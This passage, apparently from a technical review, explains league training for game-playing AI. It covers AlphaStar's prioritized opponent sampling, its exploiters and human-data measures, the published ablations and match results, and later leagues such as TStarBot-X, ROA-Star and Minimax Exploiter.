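| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 4.8% | 28.6% | 66.7% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 0.4% | 15.5% | 84.1% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 5 | Under 0.001% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| x(1 − x) | 10.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% |

The main text of the paper describes the case p = 1, in which an opponent's share is proportional to how often it beats the learner. Two open reimplementations use p = 2 for the main agents. One is in DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library (*Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*). The other is mini-AlphaStar, a small-scale version that Liu, Wang and colleagues built from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode (*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, 2021).

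The weighting matters more in a large pool. If the learner beats each of 800 stored players 95% of the time and one other player only 30% of the time, it would play about 0.12% of its games against the difficult one under uniform sampling and about 20% under (1 − x)² weighting.

### From the average opponent to the worst

Vinyals and colleagues describe the first weighting as a smooth approximation of max-min optimization, which maximizes a policy's lowest win rate against any single member of the pool. Fictitious self-play corresponds to max-average optimization, which maximizes the policy's average win rate over the pool.

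These aims can conflict. One policy might beat the three opponents 95%, 70% and 30% of the time, and another might beat them 65%, 65% and 60% of the time. The first has the better average, 65% against about 63%, but its worst result is 30%, compared with 60% for the second.

Calculus shows why PFSP tends to favor the second policy. When a learner improves in small steps against opponents sampled in proportion to (1 − x)^p, it moves in the direction that most reduces the sum of (1 − x)^(p+1) over the pool. With p = 0, which is uniform sampling, this is the sum of its loss rates, so the learner improves its average. With p = 2, it is the sum of the cubed loss rates, which is 0.37 for the first policy and 0.15 for the second. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the objective approaches max-min.

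DeepMind had a practical reason to prefer this. A learner that trains against a uniform mixture can ignore an exploit, a strong but rare counterstrategy, with little effect on its average win rate. In the pool of 801 players, raising the win rate against the difficult opponent from 30% to 95% would raise the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

If the pool contained every possible opponent, a true max-min policy would be a Nash equilibrium strategy and have the lowest possible exploitability. But the league's pool contains only strategies its learners have found, and PFSP can't add others.

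The (1 − x)^p weighting also has a disadvantage. It gives the largest share of games to opponents the learner can't beat, and a learner that wins one game in a hundred gets very few examples of what works. The other weighting, x(1 − x), avoids this. It is the variance of a win-or-loss result, so it is highest for even matches and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. DeepMind used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

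### What the main agents play

A main agent plays 35% of its games as self-play, 50% as prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) against all stored players, and 15% as PFSP against past main exploiters and *forgotten* players, which are past main agents it can no longer beat. If there are no such players, the 15% goes to self-play.

Self-play is slightly broader in AlphaStar than in the other systems, because a main agent's opponent can be the current main agent of any race. If opponents are split evenly among the three races, a main agent plays about 12% of its games against its own current version. Vinyals and colleagues say the self-play games preserve the fast learning typical of self-play.

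It can be hard to tell which players a learner has forgotten how to beat, because it naturally wins less often against its recent copies, which are nearly as strong as it is, than against its old ones. DI-engine first looks for a past main exploiter that the main agent beats in less than about 30% of games. If it finds none, it picks one of the current main agents and checks whether the learner's win rate against any of that agent's stored copies is below a higher threshold.

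This second test can mistake a strong recent copy for a forgotten one. The code contains a function that would prevent this, but the developers have disabled it. The function would start from the newest copy and work back, ignoring copies for as long as the learner's win rate keeps rising. Suppose the learner beats five successive copies, from oldest to newest, in 95%, 90%, 80%, 65% and 55% of games. The function would ignore all five. If the win rates were 95%, 60%, 80%, 65% and 55%, it would keep the first three for checking, because the learner beats the second copy less often than the newer third one, as you would expect if it had forgotten how to beat the second.

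PFSP reacts to forgetting faster than OpenAI Five's rule, under which an old version's score never rose. If a learner forgets how to beat an opponent, PFSP matches them more often as soon as the learner's estimated win rate against that opponent falls. This requires current estimates, but a main agent rarely plays opponents it seems to beat easily. DeepMind therefore ran separate *evaluators*, which played additional games between league members to keep the win rates up to date.

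### What the exploiters play

Main exploiters attack the current main agents. After a reset, an exploiter is only as good as the imitation network and may lose almost every game. When its chance of winning is below 20%, it can play against the main agents' stored copies instead, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting. If it wins 2% of games against one copy and 40% against an older one, the older copy gets 92% of these games. The (1 − x)² weighting would give 73% to the newer copy.

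Vinyals and colleagues write that an exploiter plays older copies of the main agents "half of the time, and if" the chance of winning is below 20%. This wording leaves unclear whether an exploiter below 20% still plays the current main agents in half its games. Both reimplementations drop the "half of the time" and use the older copies whenever the win rate is too low. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 10%.

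League exploiters use PFSP to choose opponents from all stored players, including other exploiters. They train to find strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if those strategies have obvious weaknesses. Main exploiters don't train against them, so nothing forces them to become robust.

The resets keep an exploiter from spending the whole run refining one attack. Each time the league stores a main exploiter, the exploiter starts again from human-like play. In KataGo's nine rounds of training, by contrast, each adversary started from the previous one. A reset exploiter may find the same weakness again, but if the main agent has fixed it, the exploiter has to look for another.

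### One exploit, from discovery to repair

This invented example follows the published rules, and DI-engine's version of them where the paper gives no details. Suppose the Protoss main agent has stopped building units that can detect invisible enemies because few of its opponents use invisible units.

1. **Discovery.** The Terran main exploiter has just gone back to imitating humans, so in some of its games it builds invisible Banshees. It wins 5% of its games against the Protoss main agent and therefore practices against older copies. The games with Banshees go better than the rest, so training makes them more common.
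2. **Attack.** Once the exploiter wins more than 20% of its games against the current Protoss agent, it plays that agent directly. It eventually wins 75% of them. However, the Terran and Zerg main agents still build detectors and hold it to 40%.
3. **Storing.** The exploiter hasn't beaten all three main agents, so it continues until it reaches 4 billion steps, which takes about a day at the speed that Han and colleagues calculated. The main agents play only stored players and each other, so the Protoss agent can't meet the attack until the league stores this copy. The exploiter then starts over.
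4. **Repair.** The stored copy joins 600 others, of which 80 are past main exploiters. The Protoss agent beats all of these 95% of the time but wins only 25% against the new one. With p = 2, the new copy gets 27% of the general PFSP games and 74% of the games set aside for special attention. Altogether it is the opponent in about a quarter of the agent's games, compared with 0.17% under uniform sampling. The agent loses many of these games until it learns to build detectors again.
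5. **Maintenance.** When the agent wins 90% of the games, the copy's share falls to about 0.3%. If the agent later forgets the defense and its win rate drops to 50%, the share goes back up to about 7%.

The repair depends on the exploiter finding the attack. The main agent also practices against only one frozen version of it, so it might still lose to Banshees that arrive a minute earlier or attack from another side. KataGo's repaired networks likewise lost to slightly different rings. The league keeps adding new exploiters, which should find such a variation if it is easy enough to reach from human-like play.

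### Human games as a second guard against forgetting

Playing against the pool makes a main agent keep its defenses against old strategies, but it doesn't make the agent keep the ability to play those strategies itself. DeepMind used records of human games in three ways to preserve that ability.

Every learner started by imitating human players. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting networks played better than about 84% of ranked players and could build every unit in the game. Because a learner that starts this way can already build units such as Banshees, it doesn't have to discover the whole sequence of steps by chance.

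A penalty then discouraged the learners from moving too far from the imitation network. It grew as a learner's probabilities for its next action diverged from the imitation network's in the same situation. If people often chose an action that the learner had nearly stopped choosing, the penalty pushed that action's probability back up, even when no current opponent made the action necessary.

The penalty applies only to situations that come up in the training games, so it can't preserve a main agent's skill with a kind of army that the agent never builds. DeepMind's third measure helps to bring the missing situations back. In some games, the main agent received a summary of a strategy from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. The summary, which the paper calls *z*, lists the first 20 units and buildings the person made, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades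 that appeared during the game.

The reward for construction order depended on the *edit distance*, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, and the agent left out only the Assimilator, the distance was 1. The reward for the rest of the summary depended on how many entries differed. Each of these rewards was active 25% of the time. In other games the agent had no summary and chose its own strategy, as it did when it later played people online.

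These measures also affected the opponents. A main agent that practices many human openings is a more varied opponent in self-play, and its stored copies can play those openings too. Exploiters start their search near human play after every reset, so the first weaknesses they find are probably ones people could find too. Choi argues that this matters because strategies developed without any contact with humans may not be relevant against human players.

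Liu and colleagues object that AlphaStar relies too much on human data, which makes it more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. The penalty does discourage unusual play, even when it would win. But Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's announcement and credited this to the league. The human data may limit the league more through the attacks that the exploiters miss. If an attack takes many coordinated steps and no human has tried it, it is as hard for them to discover as the Banshee attack would be for a learner starting from nothing.

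## What was measured about AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league combined self-play, a pool of past versions, exploiters and human data, so we can't tell from its final strength how much each contributed. DeepMind therefore ran *ablations*, smaller training runs that each left out or changed one component. Vinyals and colleagues report these runs along with measurements from the full 44-day league and from online games against people.

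The ablations used one map, Kairos Junction, and only Protoss against Protoss. Each run stopped after 10 billion steps, about 5% of the training each learner received in the full league. At the full league's speed, that takes a little over two days. By default, a run had only main agents, which played half their games as self-play and half as prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP).

The researchers rated each variant with 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. Some of these agents followed one of 17 strategies the team had chosen. The other 40 were early players from the full league, 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters.

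### Strength and forgetting

One experiment compared four rules for choosing opponents. The researchers measured Elo rating and forgetting. To measure forgetting, they recorded the current agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions at each point in training, then averaged these rates over the run.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
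| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Even an agent that forgot nothing would score well below 100% on the second measure, because its newest stored copy is always nearly as strong as the agent itself. With plain self-play, the agent on average lost slightly more than half its games against the past version it did worst against, while with any of the other rules it won about 70% of such games.

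This difference barely shows in the Elo ratings, which on their own would suggest that the pool of past versions hardly mattered. Self-play came within 21 points of the best rule, so the best rule would be expected to score only 51% or 52% in a direct match. The paper gives two Elo formulas that don't quite agree, and under both of them a point is worth less than in chess.

Part of the reason is that the test agents were not the learner's own past versions. If it forgot how to beat an ancestor, its rating would fall only if some test agent played in a similar way. Elo also averages over opponents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a 2018 paper on rating systems, gives the exact condition under which it loses no information. Let L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is a win probability. Elo can fit three players exactly only if

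L(A beats B) + L(B beats C) + L(C beats A) = 0

If A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time and A beats C 91% of the time, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. If C instead beats A 76% of the time, the sum is about 3.5, and no set of ratings can reproduce the results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes giving each player a few numbers besides its rating to describe the cyclic part of the results.

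Unlike plain self-play, fictitious self-play kept its ability to beat past versions, but it had the lowest rating of the four methods, probably because it played so many games against opponents it already beat. PFSP added 130 points without much effect on forgetting. Mixing in self-play added another 267, so in these runs most of the strength came from self-play, while training against the pool of past versions limited forgetting.

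The forgetting measure can mislead, because a low win rate against an old version may reflect a rock-paper-scissors relationship between strategies rather than forgetting. The runs were also too short to show whether an agent would lose a skill it hadn't needed for weeks. If they stored a copy every 2 billion steps, as the full league did, each main agent had only about five past versions by the end.

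### Adding the exploiters

A second experiment started with main agents only, then added main exploiters, and finally league exploiters too.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

*Relative population performance* applies Balduzzi and colleagues' method for scoring populations to two whole leagues. The score is the first league's expected win rate when both play their best mixtures. Suppose league A has two players, league B has two players, and A's players win this often:

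| | Against B1 | Against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80% | 30% |
| A2 | 40% | 70% |

If A had only A1, B would always send B2, and A would win 30% of the games. With both players, A can send A1 in three eighths of the games and A2 in the rest. A then wins 55% of the games whichever player B sends, and B can hold A to 55% by sending each of its own two players half the time. A's relative population performance is therefore 55%.

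In this example, A's score rose from 30% to 55% although A1 didn't improve. A league can always leave a new member out of its mixture, so adding a player can't lower its score against a fixed opponent. Part of the rise from 6% to 62% may likewise have come from the exploiters contributing as members of the league, whereas people would face only a main agent. Vinyals and colleagues also don't say which league the larger leagues were beating in these comparisons.

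The Elo ratings are more relevant because they measure only the main agents. They rose by 284 points in total, which means an expected score of 67% or 76% against the version trained without exploiters, depending on the formula. The experiment may exaggerate this gain for two reasons. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, so a main agent that had trained against league exploiters faced a familiar kind of opponent. Each exploiter is also an additional learner, so the larger leagues probably used more computing power, and there was no test of giving that extra power to the main agents instead.

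### Human data and speed limits

Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters in these short runs.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

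The agent without human data was weaker than StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when it started from the imitation network. The penalty that keeps an agent close to human play added 380 points, more than both types of exploiter combined. A longer run might have narrowed these gaps by giving the agents more time to discover strategies themselves.

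AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Removing this limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, almost as much as adding main exploiters had raised it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may work on controlling its units more precisely instead of learning varied strategies. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO who worked with DeepMind, made a similar observation in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. He said that before the limits, the program often favored a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, but that its strategies became more diverse soon afterward.

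### Cycles in the full league

At the end of the full run, DeepMind had every player in the league play every other. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, meaning sets of three players in which each beats the next in at least 70% of their games. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents only.

Part of this gap comes from the number of players of each type. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023), which analyzes the league's results, gives the league's size as 888 players. If each of the three main agents contributed 86 players, as Han and colleagues calculated, there were 258 main-agent players. They form about 2.8 million possible trios, while about 113 million trios include at least one exploiter. Cycles therefore make up about 0.007% of the trios of main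 agents and about 2.6% of the trios with an exploiter. Comparing these rates instead of the raw counts reduces the difference from 15,000-fold to about 370-fold.

The league's rules should produce a large difference, because an exploiter can succeed with one narrow attack, while main agents keep practicing against everything in the pool. The count also leaves out milder cycles, such as three main agents that each beat the next in 65% of games.

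### Did training cycle or regress?

Vinyals and colleagues write that their results suggest the learning algorithm "does not cycle or regress". Their main evidence comes from computing the Nash equilibrium among all players stored so far at many points during the run. The equilibrium mixture consisted mostly of recent players. For example, one main-agent player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated that player completely.

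This is good evidence that the league as a whole made progress. If it had cycled, old players would still have beaten some of the new ones and kept a share of the mixture. But one agent can forget how to beat an old strategy without affecting the mixture, as long as another agent still beats it. Suppose the current Protoss agent loses 60% of its games to an old player, while the current Terran agent beats that old player 90% of the time and plays evenly with the Protoss agent. An equilibrium can then give the Protoss agent up to 80% of the weight and the old player none. DeepMind deployed one network per race, so a person playing against the Protoss agent could still use the old strategy.

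The main exploiters' ratings also fell during the run, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. That is plausible, but these ratings came from games against the whole league, while a main exploiter trains only to beat the main agents. A lower rating could therefore mean that its attacks had become narrower. Each exploiter also trained for at most 4 billion steps before starting over, or about 2% of a main agent's training by the end of the run. By comparison, the attack that first exposed KataGo's weakness with rings took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, although that attacker had no human games to start from.

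DeepMind also tested the main agents against the 17 chosen strategies, which included a rush with Photon Cannons and an early switch to flying units. To create these opponents, the researchers trained agents without exploiters and had each follow a fixed summary of a human strategy. The main agents beat a growing share of them over time. (The chart's caption describes a growing share of opponents that beat the main agents, but the chart's axis and the main text make the intended meaning clear.) A main agent counted as beating an opponent if it won more than half of 160 games, so narrow and overwhelming wins counted the same.

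These opponents had not been part of the league, but their strategies weren't necessarily new to the main agents, which also practiced strategies from human games. DeepMind had thought of the 17 strategies itself. Tests against them and the league's stored players could not reveal a weakness that neither the learners had found nor the researchers suspected. The paper doesn't report training a new opponent against the frozen final agents, which Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo.

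Even 888 players are a tiny sample of the possible ones. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that StarCraft contains cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies, even when games last only 10 minutes. The proof uses artificial players that signal a number to each other through their early actions, then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair of numbers. With enough possible numbers, any pattern of wins and losses can occur, including very long cycles.

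Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to be most common among mediocre players and rare among the best, which gives the set of strategies the shape of a spinning top. They found this pattern in samples of players from nine real games, and the 2023 analysis of AlphaStar's league broadly supports it. The league's main agents formed few cycles, which fits the pattern, but strong players can still have serious weaknesses, as KataGo did.

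### The matches against TLO and MaNa

The earlier demonstration version of AlphaStar played two professionals in December 2018. On December 12, it beat TLO, who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. MaNa was one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players, according to DeepMind. Each game was against a different agent, so neither player could learn an agent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

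The wins may also have depended on speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured how many actions players took in their busiest five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he doubted that any went above 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa, and it wasted none of those actions. It could also see everything its units could see without moving a camera around the map.

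DeepMind then trained a new agent that had to move the camera as people do. After seven days of training, the agent was well above both professionals in DeepMind's internal ratings, but it lost a live game to MaNa on January 24, 2019. Irpan writes that MaNa made *drops*, landing units from a flying transport, and that AlphaStar wasted time marching its army back and forth across the map. MaNa also scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals that overpowered AlphaStar's Stalkers, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*.

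In its announcement that day, DeepMind wrote that league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". One loss by a prototype doesn't refute this, and Korzekwa lists three possible explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had easily exploitable flaws that MaNa discovered only in his sixth game. Korzekwa favors the first two. As evidence that the agent needed more training, he notes that the agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as this one, and that they lost 94% of their games to the agents that beat MaNa.

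### Ninety games on the public ladder

The final version played anonymously in the summer of 2019 on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, which matches players with opponents of similar strength. Each race's agent played 30 rated games.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 won | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
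| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 won | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 won | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

These ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. DeepMind acknowledged that about 50 to 100 people were still better, according to BBC News' *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*.

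AlphaStar played anonymously so that the games would fairly measure its ordinary strength, but the anonymity was hard to maintain. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that during an earlier test of a mid-training version, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind ended that test early and then spread the final version's games over several accounts.

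The same anonymity kept people from exploiting AlphaStar systematically. Someone who beat it with a trick usually couldn't tell that the opponent was a program, or find it again to repeat the trick. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". OpenAI Five's public trial was a better test of this, because teams could repeat whatever had worked.

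### Weaknesses that players noticed

Players found flaws in AlphaStar even without repeated games against it. Some recognized it afterward in their replays because it never used the keyboard shortcuts that good players use to select groups of units. Korzekwa watched a number of these games during the test and saw the program construct buildings that trapped it in its own base, crowd its units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach an enemy, and stick with tactics that weren't working. The flaws reminded him of the one MaNa had exploited. He couldn't be certain that every account was AlphaStar, and some of the games may have been played by versions from before training ended.

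Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top three players, told BBC News about a game in which AlphaStar faced an unusual army of only flying units. He said AlphaStar "didn't really know how to respond" and lost without adapting. He added that good players tend to use standard styles, while weaker players more often do strange things. If so, AlphaStar's Grandmaster opponents rarely used such strategies against it, and its rating depended little on whether it could handle them.

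There were also signs that the exploiters had helped. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, credited this habit especially to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any gap. But TLO had also seen AlphaStar make many mistakes, such as blowing up its own units. In a comment DeepMind published with the final results, MaNa said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

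After the first matches, Irpan suggested a more direct test in which one professional would play a long series against a single agent. This would have shown whether a person could learn to exploit the agent and whether the agent would adapt. In the ladder games, AlphaStar used one network for each race, but opponents met it by chance and under changing account names.

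## Later leagues in StarCraft II and smaller games

Two teams at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league with much less hardware, and both saw its exploiters stop finding weaknesses. Each team changed how exploiters start and what they train on. One team then had professionals play 20 games each against a single agent, much as Irpan had suggested. Researchers have since repeated the same training with different opponents in simpler games, which takes too much computation to do at full scale in StarCraft.

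### A small copy of the league

Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X on 144 graphics processors, and AlphaStar's league had processed training data about 30 times as fast. The program played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. The team first copied AlphaStar's rules, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving but never became versatile. In several attempts it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with Zerglings or a push with Roaches. The league as a whole also used few types of unit.

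AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for about a day at most before starting over. TStarBot-X would have needed more than ten days to train an exploiter for the same number of steps, so its league would rarely have gained a new player. When the team gave exploiters fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never started over, and the gap grew as training went on.

DeepMind took the falling ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Han and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that the main exploiters could rarely keep up, and argue that the computing power for training them would have been better used elsewhere. The ratings fit both interpretations, since an exploiter can fail either because the main agents have few weaknesses left or because it is too weak to exploit the ones they have.

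The team made three changes:

- **Exploiters with different starting points.** The team trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters started from these networks. Exploiters also stopped discarding all their progress. A new one could continue from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, and it started afresh only if there was none.
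- **Hand-written rules.** In a few situations, a penalty pushed the main agent toward a move that the team had chosen. After seeing an enemy flying unit, for example, it should construct a building that lets it produce units that can shoot upward.
- **A moving anchor.** AlphaStar's main agents paid a penalty for moving away from human play. TStarBot-X's main agent also paid one, late in training, for moving away from its own version of about 12 hours earlier.

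The researchers tested these changes in week-long runs on the same hardware, with 32 processors for training the main agent and another 64 shared by the exploiters. This makes the comparison cleaner than DeepMind's test of exploiters, in which larger leagues probably used more computing power. The new exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger than those of the copied league, although the league as a whole improved only slightly. The rules brought a small further improvement, and the moving anchor brought a large one.

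The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 players. On the last day, the main agent beat all of them more than half the time except a few of the newest exploiters, so it had kept its defenses against old opponents. It also built different armies against different exploiters, such as many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers, which can attack from underground. However, the hand-written rules covered both situations, so these choices don't show that it had learned to adapt from playing the exploiters.

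Four strong human players won one of their 36 games against TStarBot-X. Two Masters lost all 24 of their games, and two Grandmasters lost 7–0 and 4–1. The player who won a game said that the program was bad at multitasking. Nobody played more than 13 games, which is too few to reveal much about a program's weak points. TStarBot-X could also see the whole area around its units without moving a camera.

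### Exploiters with goals

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues reported the same problem in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that an exploiter searching through all StarCraft strategies becomes less likely to find a weakness as the main agent improves. In their own league, ROA-Star, most exploiters therefore try one specific strategy at a time.

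The strategies come from 193 summaries of human games, like those that AlphaStar's main agents practiced. At each reset, an exploiter gets one of three assignments and keeps it until the next reset:

| Share of resets | Starting point | What the exploiter practices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Imitation network | No set strategy, as in AlphaStar |
| 30% | Current main agent | A strategy with which the main agent often wins |
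| 50% | Imitation network | A strategy that the main agent carries out badly |

An exploiter that starts from the main agent already plays well, so it can look for small faults in how the main agent controls its units. An exploiter that practices a strategy the main agent rarely faces in self-play can expose a gap in the main agent's defenses.

The second kind of exploiter needed a new reward because AlphaStar's reward for following a human build order gave partial credit, which the exploiters earned by making the common units and buildings while skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item only until the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the exploiter toward the item it had missed. In tests on six unusual build orders, the exploiters never got the last item right with AlphaStar's reward. With the new method, they got it right in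 50% to 80% of the games in which they had built everything before it correctly.

ROA-Star also gives its agents an estimate of what the opponent has built out of sight. A separate network produces it from the enemy units and buildings seen so far, and agents earn extra reward when their scouting makes it more accurate. After five days of training, the researchers compared main agents with and without this addition against four fixed strategies. Against an attack with Stalkers, the win rate was 52% with the addition and 22% without it. Against the other three strategies, it was 6 to 10 percentage points higher with the addition.

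For the main comparison, the team trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days each on the same hardware. All the players from both leagues then played a round robin of 100 games per pair.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any one player | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance against the other league | 22% | 78% |

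One player beat the rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent in 99 games out of 100, which an average of 70% doesn't show. In the rebuilt league, at least, the main agent clearly hadn't become robust, even though the exploiters failed more and more often.

The comparison somewhat favors ROA-Star. Each main agent had trained against players from its own league, and ROA-Star's league contained the more dangerous exploiters. ROA-Star's agent had therefore practiced against many of the hardest opponents in the tournament, while its rival had never faced them. A fairer test would use opponents that were new to both agents. Huang and colleagues also changed the exploiters and the scouting at the same time, although their shorter runs suggest that each change helped.

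The original AlphaStar had similar gaps. According to Huang and colleagues, recordings of its online games show Grandmaster players beating it easily with uncommon strategies such as a Photon Cannon rush. DeepMind had tested its main agents against a cannon rush, but the attackers were programs following a fixed plan, so the test could easily have missed what a skilled player can do with the same strategy.

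### Twenty games against the same agent

ROA-Star's final version trained for 50 days. The paper describes the savings over AlphaStar as orders of magnitude, but ROA-Star's main agent took about a quarter as many training steps as one of AlphaStar's main agents. Three professionals then each played 20 games against this one agent, in two sessions of ten games held a week apart. They could watch recordings of their games during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for the agent's weaknesses in different ways. A fourth professional, herO, played two short matches.

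| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

This is a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games, in which nobody could practice against the program. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players never found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star continually, but they also report that it led all three professionals at first and won less often as they learned more about it. It finished level with Jieshi and MacSed, so it must have lost more than half of the games after its early lead. With only 20 games per player, some of this decline could be luck. But we would also expect a decline if the players were learning to exploit a program that couldn't learn from them, and the series ended too early to show how far it would go.

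### Making exploiters cheaper

An exploiter normally finds out whether its moves were any good only when the game ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up its learning by using information that the main agent already has. A main agent of the type they trained contains an estimate of its own prospects in every situation. The games are zero-sum, so whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. After each of its moves, the exploiter therefore receives

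r − αγV

Here r is the ordinary reward, which is zero until the game ends, and V is the main agent's estimate of its prospects after the move. The discount factor γ is just below 1, and α is a small constant. The most ambitious tests used *For Honor*, a sword-fighting game from Ubisoft, where some of the researchers worked. A win counted +10 and a loss −10, and α was 0.01. If the main agent's estimate after a move is 2 instead of 6, the exploiter therefore immediately receives about 0.04 points more, which is tiny compared with the reward for winning.

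The method relies on an opponent's evaluations, which may be wrong. In a test with Connect 4, the opponent looked only three moves ahead and could otherwise barely evaluate a position. A learner that relied entirely on these evaluations never learned to play well. One that mixed in 1% of them learned much faster than one that used only the final results.

The attacks on KataGo's rings suggest a more serious drawback. KataGo usually considered itself almost certain to win until just before it lost the ring. A reward based on its estimates would have penalized the attacker throughout the attack and could have steered it away from this strategy. The method should therefore work better on weaknesses that the main agent recognizes once it is in trouble than on those it fails to notice. A small α reduces this problem because the reward still depends mostly on winning.

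In For Honor, Bairamian and colleagues trained leagues with one main agent and one main exploiter for 24 hours, with three runs for each type of exploiter. An exploiter finished when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. A new one then started from scratch once there was a different main agent to attack. The Minimax Exploiter finished 11 times in every run. Exploiters with a bonus for landing hits or a penalty for taking them finished at most nine times, and ordinary exploiters finished even less often. In a run of more than 100 hours, the Minimax Exploiter finished 16 times and the ordinary one finished 13 times.

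Training with Minimax Exploiters also improved the main agents. The researchers took the best main agent from each setup and had each pair play 1,000 duels. The agent trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, and 66% and 70% against the other two. Each agent was the best of three runs, and they played only each other, so the results show faster progress but are little evidence of how the agents would fare against outside opponents. In a boxing game, a simple reward for every punch worked better than Minimax Exploiters.

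### Newest opponents or older ones

Smaller games take less compute, so researchers can repeat training and change only how opponents are chosen. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues did this in contests between simulated bodies, such as wrestling, and found that training against randomly chosen older opponents worked better than always training against the newest one.

Three papers extend that comparison. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained programs to play badminton rallies in a physics simulator. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one drone to keep a second drone in view and the second to escape. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used the card game Exploding Kittens.

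| | Opponents compared | Training runs | Games per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Recent versions only, or a broader mix after the first half | Five per method | 200 |
| Tang and colleagues | The newest version, all past versions equally, or past versions in proportion to how often they win | Two per method | 128 |
| Ananda Kumar | Any member of the pool, or a set minimum of fixed opponents | One per method and learning rule | 2,000 in the final tournament |

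None of the three trained exploiters, so they test the opponent pool rather than a full league. They also did not test *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that trains each new player against an equilibrium mixture of the stored ones.

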